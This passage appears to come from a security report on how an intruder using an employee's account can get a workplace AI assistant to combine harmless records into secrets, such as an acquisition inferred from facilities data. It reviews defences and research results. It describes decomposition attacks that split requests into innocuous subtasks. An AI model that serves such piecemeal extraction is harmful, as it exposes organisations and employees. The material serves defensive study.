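Removing unneeded access is the most thorough remedy, because it also stops the intruder from opening the files by hand. But it is slow: at ten seconds per file, a reviewer would need 111 hours to check the 40,000 files that one account might be able to read. Organisations therefore review whole sites and groups, which leaves some employees with too much access and others with too little. Those with too little may ask colleagues to email them copies, which the original file's permissions no longer protect.

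Microsoft offers two ways to keep material out of Copilot while this work goes on. Restricted SharePoint Search limits Copilot and company-wide search to a list of approved sites, and Restricted Content Discovery hides sites that an administrator selects. The comparison below draws on Microsoft's page about Restricted SharePoint Search, its *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content*, and Berry's *Restricted SharePoint Search Retiring Jan. 2027* (2026).

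| | Restricted SharePoint Search | Restricted Content Discovery |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Allows up to 100 sites, plus any sites attached to them through a hub | Hides individually selected sites |
| What Copilot can still find | The user's mail, chats, calendars and own files, plus up to 2,000 recent or shared items | Anything outside the hidden sites, including personal OneDrive storage |
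| Time to take effect | Within an hour | Possibly over a week for a site with more than 500,000 items |
| Licence | Included with SharePoint Online | Needs SharePoint Advanced Management, which may cost extra |

Neither feature changes who can open a file. An intruder who knows about a hidden site can still browse it or use its own search box, and Copilot in Word can still summarise a document that the user has open. Hiding a site mainly restores some of its obscurity, which helps against an intruder who doesn't know what to look for, but much less against an employee who does.

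Until recently, both features made an exception for files the user had recently opened. The exception was convenient for staff, but an intruder who takes over an account also gets its owner's recent history. In July, Microsoft (2026) announced that it was removing the exception from Restricted Content Discovery and the Copilot buttons from hidden sites. The same month, Microsoft (2026) announced that search would also enforce Restricted Access Control, a stricter setting that stops people outside chosen groups from opening a site's files.

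Hiding sites from Copilot also makes its answers worse for honest users. Microsoft warns that overusing Restricted Content Discovery can make results inaccurate or incomplete, because Copilot has less to draw on. Restricted SharePoint Search also affects ordinary searches, including those by employees who don't have Copilot.

Organisations that still rely on the approved list will also need to replace it, because it stops working after 31 January 2027 (Microsoft, *Retirement of Restricted SharePoint Search*, 2026). Microsoft won't transfer the settings automatically, so Copilot may start finding the restricted material again if an administrator does nothing.

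In the facilities case, hiding SharePoint sites would help little because the room bookings are in a calendar and the visitor passes are in an email, which neither feature covers. Hiding the travel file and the quote for desks would weaken the conclusion, but the facilities team could no longer ask Copilot about its own trips and purchases.

### Separate assistants

An organisation can also divide the material between assistants, so that one reads calendars and another reads travel records. The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommends separate agents for different functions, with strict controls on what one agent passes to another.

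Splitting the assistant into four, one each for bookings, visitors, trips and desks, takes away much of the help the intruder was getting. A single assistant can link these records itself. With four, the intruder has to suspect a connection, put the right question to each and combine the answers. Somebody who already suspects an acquisition can do that, and could paste all four answers into one of the assistants or an outside model. Separation works far better when the intruder's account can use only one of the assistants.

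When each assistant can reach only one department's data, staff also lose help with questions that draw on several sources. For example, a facilities manager who wants to know whether Thursday's visitors have a room needs both the visitor list and the calendar. If the organisation adds an assistant for each combination that somebody needs, the number can grow quickly, because ten departments can form 45 pairs and 1,013 combinations of two or more. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* rates physically separate indexes as strong protection for the most sensitive material, but lists this growth and the duplicated data among their weaknesses. It reserves them for a restricted class of documents and uses permission filters for the rest.

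### Access for a stated purpose

Purpose-based access makes permission depend on why somebody wants the data as well as who they are. Lahjouji and Colaco describe large databases that enforce this with masking views, versions of a table that hide whatever a purpose doesn't require. Someone planning desks might see each employee's name and team, while someone running the payroll would also see salary and bank details. An assistant that writes its own queries would have to run them against the view for the current task rather than the full table.

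Limiting access by purpose is more secure when the purpose comes from work that somebody else has assigned, because an intruder can lie if users declare their own purpose. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the example of an officer who may see claim 4471 because it is in her queue, but not claim 4472. An intruder using her account could read her current claims but couldn't search the whole archive.

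Limiting the assistant's access by purpose suits work that arrives as cases, such as insurance claims or support tickets. It suits research and planning less well, because people often don't know which records they need until they have looked. Someone also has to define each purpose and keep the definitions up to date.

### Temporary access and fresh sign-ins

Time limits on access help when a person needs sensitive material only occasionally. Suppose an employee needs the legal folder on two working days in every 20. With permanent access, an intruder who takes over the account for one random working day will always find the folder open. If the employee instead requests access when needed and it expires the same evening, the chance of finding it open is one in ten. The intruder could request access too, but this would leave a record, and whoever approves requests might question it. An intruder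 who keeps the account for a month can wait until the employee next requests access.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends giving agents the minimum access they need for the shortest time required, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. Fisher and Galluzzo say in *Back to the Future* that such just-in-time access is still far from universal. It takes up staff time, especially when an urgent question has to wait for an approver who is away.

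Fresh authentication means making somebody prove their identity again before a sensitive search. The joint guidance recommends that agents supply new cryptographic proof before every privileged action. That would stop an impostor program, but the intruder in the facilities account is using the company's genuine assistant. The check therefore has to involve the person, for instance by requiring the employee to touch a physical security key. This would stop someone who has stolen only a password or an open session, but not a dishonest employee, and malware on the employee's computer could wait until they had touched the key.

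Checks also become less effective if they come too often. A data agent may run dozens of searches to answer one question, and NIST warns that people who see constant requests learn to approve them without reading. Attackers already exploit this habit by sending sign-in requests until a tired victim accepts one. A single check that unlocks a sensitive collection for an hour would be less disruptive than one for every search, but an intruder who waited for the user to pass it could then search the collection until the hour ended.

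It is also hard to decide which searches are sensitive enough to require a key. Records of room bookings, visitor passes, trips and desks are all routine, so the intruder would never need a key if the rule were based on the sensitivity of each file.

### What trimming an account achieves

Suppose a facilities account can read 40,000 files, but its holder's job needs only 1,500. A collection of n files contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs:

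- Before trimming: 40,000 × 39,999 / 2 = 799,980,000 pairs
- After trimming: 1,500 × 1,499 / 2 = 1,124,250 pairs

The number of files falls by a factor of about 27, the number of pairs by a factor of about 700, and the number of sets of four by a factor of about 500,000.

The risk won't fall nearly that much, because most of the 800 million pairs are harmless, such as a canteen menu and a printer manual. The 1,500 files that remain concern the same offices, people and projects, so a pair of them is more likely to reveal something than a pair chosen at random from the original 40,000. Counting pairs also gives no extra weight to a file that discloses a secret by itself, so removing one forgotten list of passwords might reduce the risk more than removing a million pairs.

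Trimming would still be worthwhile, because it would put most of the company's other business out of the intruder's reach. But the job requires all four records that point to the acquisition, so they are among the 1,500. As *Protection Is Not One Event* puts it, zero unauthorised retrieval "says nothing about what happens when the user *is* authorized".

Official guidance has not yet solved this problem. The joint guidance tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which is cautious but hard to apply when harmless records can be combined to reveal something sensitive. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to judge the sensitivity of data once an agent has aggregated it, and whether the user is authorised to see the combined answer. NIST has published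 a summary of the replies and is still collecting comments, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre issued interim advice in August, and Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that formal guidance is still in development.

An ordinary permission rule can't answer NIST's question, because it checks each file separately.

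## Judging a sequence of questions instead of each one

A filter that judges each question separately has the same weakness as a permission rule that checks each file separately. Suppose the intruder in the facilities account asks in one afternoon who has reserved the large meeting room, which visitors need passes, where the finance director has been travelling and what furniture is on order. Facilities staff ask all four questions in a normal month. If the filter receives only the current question, its decision can't depend on what the user asked before, so a filter that allows each question from an honest employee also allows all four from the intruder. It can prevent the combination only by blocking at least one of the questions for everyone, including the facilities staff who need the answer for their work.

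A cleverer filter doesn't help, because the information it needs isn't in the question. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks an assistant to read a document that business partners may see, read a confidential quarterly report, and then send an outside partner a summary of both. Reading either document is fine, and the last request sounds routine. Detecting the violation requires knowing what the assistant has already read and who is allowed to see that material. Training a model to disclose only what a task requires, as TOP-Align does, has the same problem when every task looks innocent. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) cites an attack that split requests into harmless-looking subtasks and broke security policy 71% of the time across 14 business scenarios.

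Wang and colleagues found that the checks in current data agents examine one action at a time and never track what a session has disclosed in total. The model's own view of the conversation is a poor way to track this, because query results and old messages gradually fill the limited amount of text the model can handle at once, and the agent may stop enforcing rules it received at the start. Something outside the model therefore has to keep the history.

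The alternative is to record what each user has learned and to ask, before each new answer, what that answer would complete. If K is the set of things the user has learned, U is the set of protected facts and ⊢ again means "supports with high confidence", the assistant should withhold an answer a whenever:

K ∪ {a} ⊢ s for some fact s in U

Query auditing applies this rule to salary totals, where algebra can determine whether a combination of totals reveals an individual salary. With mail and calendars, a person or a model has to judge what someone could conclude from the records, including what an answer implies. *InferPriv* (2026) points out that an assistant choosing a vegetarian meal for its user accommodates the user's diet without mentioning it.

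### A test with divided secrets

Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, tested several versions of this defence. They divided each protected fact among several AI agents, called defenders, and gave each one a table of harmless entries. In one scenario, the first table matches customer numbers to names, the second lists what each customer bought and the third holds insurance claims. Someone who gets answers from all three defenders can work out that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, has bought a blood-pressure monitor and a cholesterol test and may be worried about his heart. They told each defender what kinds of tables the others held, but not what was in them.

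The 119 scenarios covered both sensitive and harmless conclusions. The harmless conclusions also required answers from several defenders, so a defender couldn't do well by refusing every combination. The questioner, a language model called Qwen3-32B, put its questions to the defenders one at a time. The researchers gave it a correct plan for reaching each conclusion, so a defence couldn't look good only because the questioner planned badly. But because the questioner followed a set plan, the results don't show what a persistent person would try after a refusal.

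Patil and colleagues compared six defences. In the simplest, each defender reasoned step by step about the question, using only its own table. The second also gave the defender a list of protected combinations, and the third added the earlier questions. In the fourth, which the researchers call theory of mind, the defender also estimated what the questioner already knew and what they might be trying to infer. In the fifth, one defender made the decision several times and refused if any of those decisions was a refusal. In the sixth, all the defenders pooled their questions and answers and voted, and a single vote was enough to block the answer.

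The first figure in each cell is the share of sensitive conclusions the questioner failed to reach. The second is the share of harmless conclusions the questioner reached.

| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 31.1% / 68.9% | 34.1% / 65.9% | 70.5% / 63.6% |
| Plus a list of protected combinations | 35.8% / 76.4% | 33.7% / 67.3% | 75.9% / 64.4% |
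| Plus the list and earlier questions | 29.8% / 64.4% | 39.1% / 73.9% | 92.1% / 64.0% |
| Reasoning about the questioner's aim | 88.8% / 57.1% | 96.6% / 52.9% | 94.2% / 61.6% |
| One defender voting several times | 97.1% / 57.4% | 92.7% / 61.0% | 81.1% / 65.6% |
| Shared record and vote | 86.5% / 70.2% | 89.9% / 69.7% | 88.0% / 66.3% |

Ordinary reasoning may have given Qwen and Gemini no protection. With Qwen defending, the questioner reached 68.9% of the sensitive conclusions and 68.9% of the harmless ones. With Gemini, both figures were 65.9%. If these defenders had been spotting dangerous questions, the sensitive figure should have been lower. The attacks that failed, 31% with Qwen and 34% with Gemini, probably did so for reasons unrelated to whether the conclusion was sensitive, since attempts to reach harmless conclusions failed equally often.

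Adding the earlier questions didn't fix this for the two weaker models. Qwen blocked slightly fewer attacks with them than with the list alone, and Gemini still let through about 60%. But GPT-5 went from blocking 75.9% of attacks to 92.1%, with almost no loss on harmless questions. The earlier questions seem to help only if the model can work out what they mean together. Qwen and Gemini could apparently do this only when instructed to think about the questioner's aim.

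Thinking about the aim made the defenders suspicious of harmless requests too, and harmless success fell to between 53% and 62%. Sharing a record and voting blocked slightly less in most cases but kept harmless success at 66% to 70%, slightly higher than with ordinary reasoning for all three models. Patil and colleagues conclude that the shared record gives the best balance. That holds for Qwen and Gemini if both rates count equally, but GPT-5 did about as well with just the list and the earlier questions. They also used a stricter measure, under which a defence must block the sensitive conclusion and allow the harmless one paired with it. The best result was 61.8%, so even the best defence got at least one of the two wrong in nearly four pairs out of ten.

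Defenders can block the conclusion and still reveal some of the information that leads to it. In one published case, the questioner wanted to identify employees who had taken company-funded flights to Honolulu. The defenders that considered the questioner's aim revealed who was on the flights and then stopped. The voting defenders allowed one more step before they blocked the rest. A real intruder would keep that information and would also learn from the refusal which piece mattered.

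The tables are synthetic and much tidier than a company's mail. The models date from 2025, and newer ones are probably better at using a history, though an attacker would have newer models too. A bigger problem for an organisation is that every defence except the simplest was given a list of the protected combinations. A company can list some secrets in advance, such as a pending acquisition, but it is much harder to foresee that a meeting room, some visitor passes, two trips and a quote for desks would together reveal one.

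### Labels that travel with the data

Information-flow control is a more mechanical way to keep track. It means labelling data by sensitivity and carrying the labels along as a system combines the data, so that rules apply to the results as well as the sources. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, describe a version in which each label is a list of permitted readers. Suppose that Ana, Ben and Carla may read a sales forecast, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read a contract. Anything the assistant derives from both gets the overlap of the two lists:

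{Ana, Ben, Carla} ∩ {Ben, Carla, Dev} = {Ben, Carla}

If somebody asks the assistant to send Ana a summary of both documents, a program outside the model compares her name with the label and stops the message, without having to interpret the summary. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes a similar scheme with a "current label" that covers everything the assistant has read so far. The outside partner in the earlier example would be removed from the list as soon as the assistant opened the quarterly report.

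Lahjouji and Colaco recommend information-flow control to anyone who can adopt only one advanced safeguard. It attaches labels to data that follow it through queries, notes and stored memory to the final answer, whereas access control checks data at its source. Of the mechanisms they compare, only information-flow control covers both compositional leakage and inference across a session. They rate it "emerging" rather than mature, and their comparison generally assumes an adversary who is curious but follows the rules.

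That recommendation helps much less when the intruder is the assistant's own user. The assistant reads only files that the user's account may open, so the user is on the reader list of every file it combines, and therefore in the overlap of those lists. All four facilities records are open to the facilities team, so the label check would let an intruder using a facilities account read a summary of them. Reader labels can stop an assistant from passing a conclusion to someone who couldn't have read the sources, but they can't withhold it from someone who may read them all.

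To judge a sequence of questions, somebody has to write a rule about the combination of information they draw on. A company could tag records by subject and decide that any answer drawing on both executive travel and visits by outside lawyers may go only to people who know about its deals. *APPA* (2026) partly supports such rules by pairing reader labels with a permanent log of what the agent has done, so a rule can depend on earlier actions. The company still has to know which combinations matter, a problem that *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* calls "genuinely unsolved in the general case". That paper suggests making the sources behind each answer open to inspection, limiting which resources an agent may combine, and tracking which results depend on which sources. It reports that a monitor that tracks these dependencies raised compliance with policy from 48% to 93%.

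Labels have worked well against a different hostile questioner, an outsider who tries to get private information from somebody else's assistant. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) built FlowSeal, which labels sensitive records by source and checks everything the assistant writes or shares. It leaked between 0% and 3.3% of the protected items across eight kinds of attack. It completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, while the best of the defences they compared it with completed 75.9%. FlowSeal still needs a language model to judge whether a proposed message reveals a protected record, but that model never reads the conversation, so the questioner can't use the conversation to influence its decision.

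The usual problem with labels is that they become too strict. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) explains that nobody can yet tell which of a model's inputs influenced which part of its output, so a safe system has to assume that every input influenced every part. Suppose a company has 1,000 staff and each document is open to a random half of them. After the assistant has read ten documents, only about one person has access to all ten and may therefore see everything it produces. Real permissions overlap far more, but the list of permitted readers can still only shrink as the assistant reads. Kolluri and colleagues report that strict policies of this kind have cut task completion by up to 30% on a standard test, although their study looked at attacks planted in documents and assumed that the user was trustworthy.

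*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) proposes softer labels that estimate how much information an output contains about each source. A weekly report that draws on a confidential file but reveals almost nothing about it could then circulate freely. These labels require a way to measure leakage.

### Measuring what has leaked

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, measure leakage by how much the answers change an adversary's beliefs. If the adversary gave the protected fact a probability of p before the conversation and q after it, the leakage is:

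q × log₂(q / p)

The result is in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Suppose the intruder initially thinks there is a 5% chance that the company is buying a certain competitor, and raises that to 80% after reading the four facilities records. The probability has risen sixteenfold, so the leakage is 0.8 × log₂ 16, or 3.2 bits. A rise from 0.1% to 1.6% is also sixteenfold, but it counts as only 0.064 bits, because the intruder still has no good reason to believe the purchase is happening.

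Glukhov and colleagues prove that if each answer leaks at most ε, k answers together leak at most kε plus a term for how the answers relate to one another. In the facilities case, that extra term would account for most of the leak, since each record reveals almost nothing by itself.

They also prove that any mechanism that limits leakage must limit usefulness wherever an honest question overlaps with the secret. An employee who asks which room is free on Thursday can still get an answer. But a facilities manager planning space for 140 desks wants to know who will sit at them, and that answer is more or less the secret. Better engineering can reduce unnecessary refusals, but it can't give the manager that answer while keeping it from an intruder using the manager's account.

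Leakage can also build up when several agents pass work along a chain. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, consider N agents in a row. Each has some private information and hands its output to the next, and an adversary sees only what the last agent produces. If agent i leaks at most εᵢ about its own private information, and the pieces of private information are independent of each other, the final output leaks at most:

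2^(N−1) ε₁ + 2^(N−2) ε₂ + … + ε_N

With five agents and the same limit ε for each, the terms are 16ε, 8ε, 4ε, 2ε and ε, which add up to 31ε. An organisation that sets a small limit for each agent can't assume that the whole chain stays within that limit, and it should set the strictest limits for the agents at the start.

The formula gives an upper bound, and actual leakage may be far below it. Going from two agents to five raises the bound about tenfold, but in tests on medical questions with a small Llama model, average measured leakage roughly doubled, from 0.49 to 1.05. Asif and Amiri then trained the agents to leak less, which cut those figures to 0.06 and 0.14 but lowered success on harmless tasks by six percentage points. The bound assumes an adversary who reads the output of a single chain of agents, so it doesn't cover someone who asks one assistant 40 questions.

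### Charging for each answer

*Trident* (2026) describes a system that charges for answers as it gives them. Its designers wanted to stop prompt injection, so the model that plans the agent's actions never reads untrusted text. A second model reads the text and answers the planner's questions, choosing from a fixed list of possible answers. Each answer costs log₂ of the number of possibilities:

- A yes-or-no answer costs 1 bit.
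- Choosing one of three suppliers costs log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.
- A count from 0 to 99 costs log₂ 100, or about 6.64 bits.

The amount deducted for a question doesn't depend on the answer, so the remaining budget reveals nothing about the answer. When the budget runs out, the planner gets no more answers. A typical run in one set of tests used between 19 and 26 bits. The designers estimated that a 32-bit limit would have reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 54.2% to 49.0% with GPT-4.1, and by 8 to 15 percentage points with the other three models.

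Trident limits how much planted text can influence the agent, and its designers say that this limit guarantees nothing about confidentiality. They leave for future work a separate budget that would limit what each recipient learns.

Such a budget would be hard to set. If the company could be buying any one of 500 firms, identifying the target takes log₂ 500, or about 9 bits. A budget that covers one ordinary task in Trident's tests would be enough to identify it twice. Staff also want written answers, which have no fixed list of possibilities, so it isn't obvious how many bits each should count for. Trident avoids this problem by keeping free text away from the planner, but an assistant's user has to see its answers.

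The method counts a bit of information about the canteen menu the same as a bit about the acquisition. Glukhov and colleagues' measure counts only information relevant to the secret, but the organisation would have to know what the secret is and estimate what the intruder already believed. For statistics, differential privacy removes the need for that estimate because its guarantee holds whatever the adversary knows, but nobody has an equivalent for an assistant that reads and explains mail.

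### What the record leaves out

All these defences depend on knowing what the user has already learned, but an intruder can learn things in ways the record misses. The simplest way is to use several accounts. Pooling everyone's questions would catch this, as an auditor of salary totals must do. But the facilities team asks all four questions every month, so the system would refuse whichever colleague asked last.

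An intruder can also spread questions over several days, asking one in each session. If the record resets at the end of each session, every question looks like the first. In *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built 288 synthetic cases in which no single session reveals a secret but the full history does. In one example, a user mentions an appointment date in one session and a booking code in another. Later, a public directory shows that the code belongs to a counselling programme at a particular clinic. The assistant had no reason to treat the date or the code as sensitive when it stored them.

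The researchers then gave the assistants ordinary tasks that didn't require the secret. The assistants still stated it in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, depending on how they stored and retrieved their memories, and in 22.9% when the model received the whole history. The users were innocent and the model was small, so we can't infer much about intruders from these percentages. But the cases show why a record can't keep only the answers that look important at the time. Yang and colleagues also found that removing the clues that connected the facts could change whether the assistant revealed the secret, even though every fact remained. A useful record therefore has to show which facts the user has seen and how they connect.

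Keeping everything for years would turn the record into a complete account of what each employee knows. Long-serving staff would also be refused more often than new staff, simply because they had asked more questions.

Outside knowledge never passes through the assistant, so the record misses it. The intruder may also have opened the travel file without the assistant, so the record should include files that people open directly. If the intruder copied the organisation's data to their own model, the organisation can log the copying but not what the intruder worked out with it. The record therefore shows the least that a user might know. A system could allow for this by assuming that every user knows a little more than the record shows, but it would then refuse more questions from honest users.

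### Logs, decoys and false alarms

If an organisation can't reliably stop an intruder from piecing together protected information, it can try to detect the attempt. Lahjouji and Colaco describe auditing as recording what data an agent accessed, where it passed that data and under which policy. They add that auditing observes violations but doesn't prevent them. The intruder will therefore already have the answer when an analyst reads the log entry.

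A log helps with compositional leakage only if it lists every item the assistant read to produce each answer. The question alone may look harmless, and the answer may cite two files when the assistant read six. The log also has to identify the person who asked, not just the assistant's service account.

Audit logs have had gaps. In August 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio reported that Microsoft's Copilot could sometimes summarise a file without the usual entry appearing in the audit log. Microsoft has fixed the fault, but customers who relied on the log could not have noticed the missing entries. Even a complete log doesn't help if nobody checks it for misuse, which was the problem the SharePoint red team found.

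Decoy documents give a clearer signal than ordinary files because nobody needs to open them for work. In 1987, Clifford Stoll, who ran computers at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California, created fake files about a military network to keep an intruder connected long enough to trace the call. A company that wants to protect its acquisition plans could plant a false memo about a deal and send an alert whenever someone reads it.

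An assistant can make decoys more likely to catch an intruder, but also more likely to mislead honest employees and cause false alarms. An intruder who asks a broad question about the company's plans may trigger a decoy without choosing to open it. An honest employee may do the same, because the assistant searches by meaning and retrieves whatever seems relevant. The assistant may then tell that employee that the company is buying a firm it has never considered. To avoid this, the organisation could have the system raise the alert but remove the decoy before the model reads it. Honest searches would still cause false alarms, so a decoy works best on a subject that few people have reason to ask about. A decoy also catches only people whose searches retrieve it. The intruder in the facilities account could reach the conclusion from four genuine records without retrieving a decoy.

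Another signal is how widely a person's questions range. Somebody exploring an unfamiliar company may ask about payroll, contracts, servers and the board in one afternoon, while most employees keep to a few subjects. But new employees, internal auditors and anyone preparing a report for the chief executive also ask about many subjects. The intruder in the facilities case wouldn't stand out, because all the questions are about facilities.

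Even a very accurate detector will raise mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose a large company's assistant handles 200,000 sessions a day and two are hostile. The detector flags 90% of hostile sessions and wrongly flags only 0.1% of honest ones:

- Hostile sessions flagged: 2 × 0.9 = 1.8
- Honest sessions flagged: 199,998 × 0.001 ≈ 200

Fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, the company needs about 34 hours of analysts' time every day. Analysts who have dismissed 100 false alarms in a row may well dismiss a real one. Half of the alarms would be real only if the detector wrongly flagged no more than about one honest session in 111,000.

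Combining signals can reduce false alarms. Suppose the company investigates only flagged sessions that also touched a decoy, and that half of the flagged hostile sessions touched one but only 1% of the flagged honest ones did. That leaves 0.9 real alarms and 2 false ones a day, which one analyst could handle in a morning. But the company now catches 45% of hostile sessions instead of 90%. The calculation also assumes that the two signals are unrelated for honest users, and they often won't be. An employee legitimately researching acquisitions might set off both.

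### Whether a central log favours the defender

Assistants arguably help defenders more than this arithmetic suggests. An intruder who uses the assistant writes down what they want, in plain language and in one place, whereas one who browses by hand leaves hundreds of small traces in several systems, and an analyst has to guess what they were looking for. The analyst can learn far more about the user's purpose from a question about which competitor the company might buy than from a list of opened files.

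This advantage depends on the intruder being careless. Someone who knows that the company reads the log can ask about rooms, visitors, trips and desks separately, then combine the answers themselves. They would lose much of the help that made the assistant attractive, so the log may deter intruders even if the company rarely catches them. But the intruders who need that help least would be the hardest to spot.

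A complete log is also a valuable target because it contains the questions and probably the answers, including conclusions the assistant has drawn from scattered records. An intruder who got into it could read other people's finished analysis. The company would have to protect the log at least as carefully as the most sensitive file the assistant can read.

Reading employees' questions also intrudes on their privacy. People ask an assistant about sick pay, parental leave, how to report a manager for harassment and how much notice they must give before resigning. A security team that reads every question would learn all of this about colleagues who have done nothing wrong. In Germany, employers generally need the works council's agreement before they introduce technology that can monitor employees' behaviour. Staff who feel watched may also take their questions, and the documents that go with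 them, to outside chatbots that the company can't log.

The company can better protect employees' privacy by having software do the routine checks and requiring two people to approve before anyone reads the text of a question. It can also delete the text after a few weeks and keep the list of files behind each answer for longer. The list reveals less about an employee's private life than the questions do, but it can still expose personal matters, since someone who keeps opening the parental-leave policy is probably expecting a child.

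That list is most useful once the company suspects a leak. Suppose a newspaper names the competitor two weeks before the announcement. Investigators then have an idea of what the intruder wanted, which makes the two hostile sessions easier to find among 200,000. They can search for anyone whose answers drew on the room bookings, the visitor passes, the finance director's trips and the quote for desks, even if those answers were given on different days. Some of the matches will be facilities staff doing their jobs, but there may be only a dozen people to talk to.

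## Choosing how flexible the interface should be

Investigators can search the log for whoever read the four facilities records, but by then the intruder has the secret. An organisation can act earlier by limiting the kinds of question its assistant accepts. If the facilities assistant could say only whether a room was free, the intruder would not have seen the code word on the bookings. But the assistant also couldn't help a manager find out why the third floor was always full.

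### From fixed reports to agents

Each design below accepts more kinds of question than the one above it.

| Interface | What users gain | What an intruder gains |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reports | Checked figures on the usual subjects | Whatever the reports contain, and changes from month to month |
| Forms with a few parameters | Figures for a chosen team or period | Totals to subtract, if the menus allow overlapping groups |
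| Approved query templates | Ordinary-language questions on expected subjects | Any harmful combination that the reviewers missed |
| Free questions over one collection | Answers that nobody planned for | Quick summaries of that collection, to combine with others by hand |
| Free questions over everything | Answers that join several sources | The same joins, without having to know the organisation |
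| An agent that plans its own searches | Help with a vague or lengthy task | Results from a broad aim, without knowing which questions to ask |

A template is a query that somebody has written and checked in advance. The user types an ordinary question, and the model chooses a template and fills in the blanks, such as a date or a floor. If the template for rooms returns only "free" or "taken", rewording the question won't reveal the name on the booking.

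Forms and templates also let the organisation check for leaks before anyone uses them. Suppose a payroll form has menus for ten departments, twelve months and four grades, each with an extra option for "all". It can produce 11 × 13 × 5 = 715 totals, few enough for a program to calculate every one and check whether any combination exposes a salary. If users can ask questions in their own words, they might select any group of employees, and a department of 40 people contains about 1.1 trillion possible groups.

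*Every Query Counts* (2020) gives a similar reason for standard questions. It found that when analysts explored a dataset freely under differential privacy, even basic exploration needed a large privacy budget. It concluded that such analysis could not be both acceptably accurate and acceptably private, and urged analysts to agree on a standard set of statistics. Designers could then tune those statistics to give the best accuracy for a given privacy budget.

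### A rule for choosing

An organisation can compare designs by estimating what each is worth in a year:

value = benefit − p × L

Here p is the chance that an intruder takes over an account during the year. L is the loss the assistant would then add to what the same intruder could cause with ordinary search.

A hypothetical company is choosing between an assistant that searches everything, one limited to each user's department, and one that uses only templates. All amounts are in millions of pounds.

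| Design | Benefit | Extra loss | Value if p = 1% | Value if p = 10% | Value if p = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 6 | 60 | 5.4 | 0 | −12 |
| Department-only | 5 | 20 | 4.8 | 3 | −1 |
| Templates | 2 | 5 | 1.95 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The open and department-only designs are worth the same when 6 − 60p = 5 − 20p, which gives p = 2.5%. The department-only and template designs are worth the same when 5 − 20p = 2 − 5p, which gives p = 20%. The company should therefore choose the open design if the yearly chance is below 2.5%, the department-only design if it is between 2.5% and 20%, and templates if it is between 20% and 40%. Above 40%, even templates lose money, so the company would do better with no assistant.

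The extra loss is the hardest input to estimate. No public case shows an intruder using a victim's assistant to work out a secret, so the company has no past losses to average. It also has to guess how much the intruder would have found without the assistant, which depends partly on whether they could copy the files and use their own model. If the open design's extra loss were 30 instead of 60, the open design would be better than the department-only design up to a 10% chance of takeover, four times the original threshold.

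The chance of takeover is easier to estimate because security teams can count stolen passwords and hijacked sessions, but it depends heavily on the number of accounts. If each account has an independent 0.1% chance per year, the yearly chance that an intruder takes over at least one is about 2.5% with 25 accounts, about 20% with 223, and over 99% with 5,000.

An open assistant may still be the right choice for some large companies. Many of those intruders will want only to send fake invoices, and many of the accounts give access to little of value. L should therefore be the average over all takeovers, which could be far below the worst case. A company that expects several takeovers a year should replace p with the expected number. It can also apply the rule separately to each group of staff, and perhaps give the open design to the 20 people who would benefit most and protect their accounts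 with security keys.

The rule leaves out some things the company should consider. If an intruder deduces that an employee is seriously ill, the employee suffers most of the harm, which a calculation of the company's own losses would miss. The rule also treats a 5% chance of losing £60 million as equivalent to a certain loss of £3 million. If a £60 million loss would bankrupt the company, it should be more cautious than the rule implies.

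The choice depends less on the total benefit than on the difference in benefit between designs. In the example, the open design is worth only £1 million a year more than the department-only design before losses. If the true difference were £500,000, the first threshold would fall from 2.5% to 1.25%. The company therefore needs to know how much of an assistant's benefit comes from searching everything.

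### What workplace assistants have saved

In the last three months of 2024, 20,000 UK civil servants had access to Microsoft 365 Copilot in a cross-government trial. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports that users estimated the assistant saved them an average of 26 minutes a day, though 17 per cent noticed no clear saving. The trial had no comparison group, and people are not very good at estimating how long a task would have taken without it.

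The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) compared survey answers from 1,716 users and 2,535 staff without licences. It estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day, after adjusting for differences such as grade, job and enthusiasm for AI. This figure appears to be an average across eight kinds of task, not a daily total, since the saving on searching for information alone was 26 minutes. Eight tasks at 19 minutes each would come to about two and a half hours a day, but when asked directly, only 30% of users said they saved more than an hour. Staff had also volunteered for licences or been nominated by colleagues, so keen users may have inflated the result despite the adjustment.

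*The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), from the Department for Business and Trade, is more sceptical. It found no robust evidence that the time savings had raised productivity, and colleagues without Copilot had noticed no improvement. But measuring productivity was not one of its main aims, so it collected little data on it.

This evaluation measured individual tasks more carefully than the others did. In 300 diaries, staff recorded how long each task took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it. The evaluators counted the time as lost if a user threw the output away or did the task only because Copilot was available. Copilot saved 1.3 hours per drafted document and 0.7 hours per search, but lost 0.6 hours each time somebody used it for scheduling.

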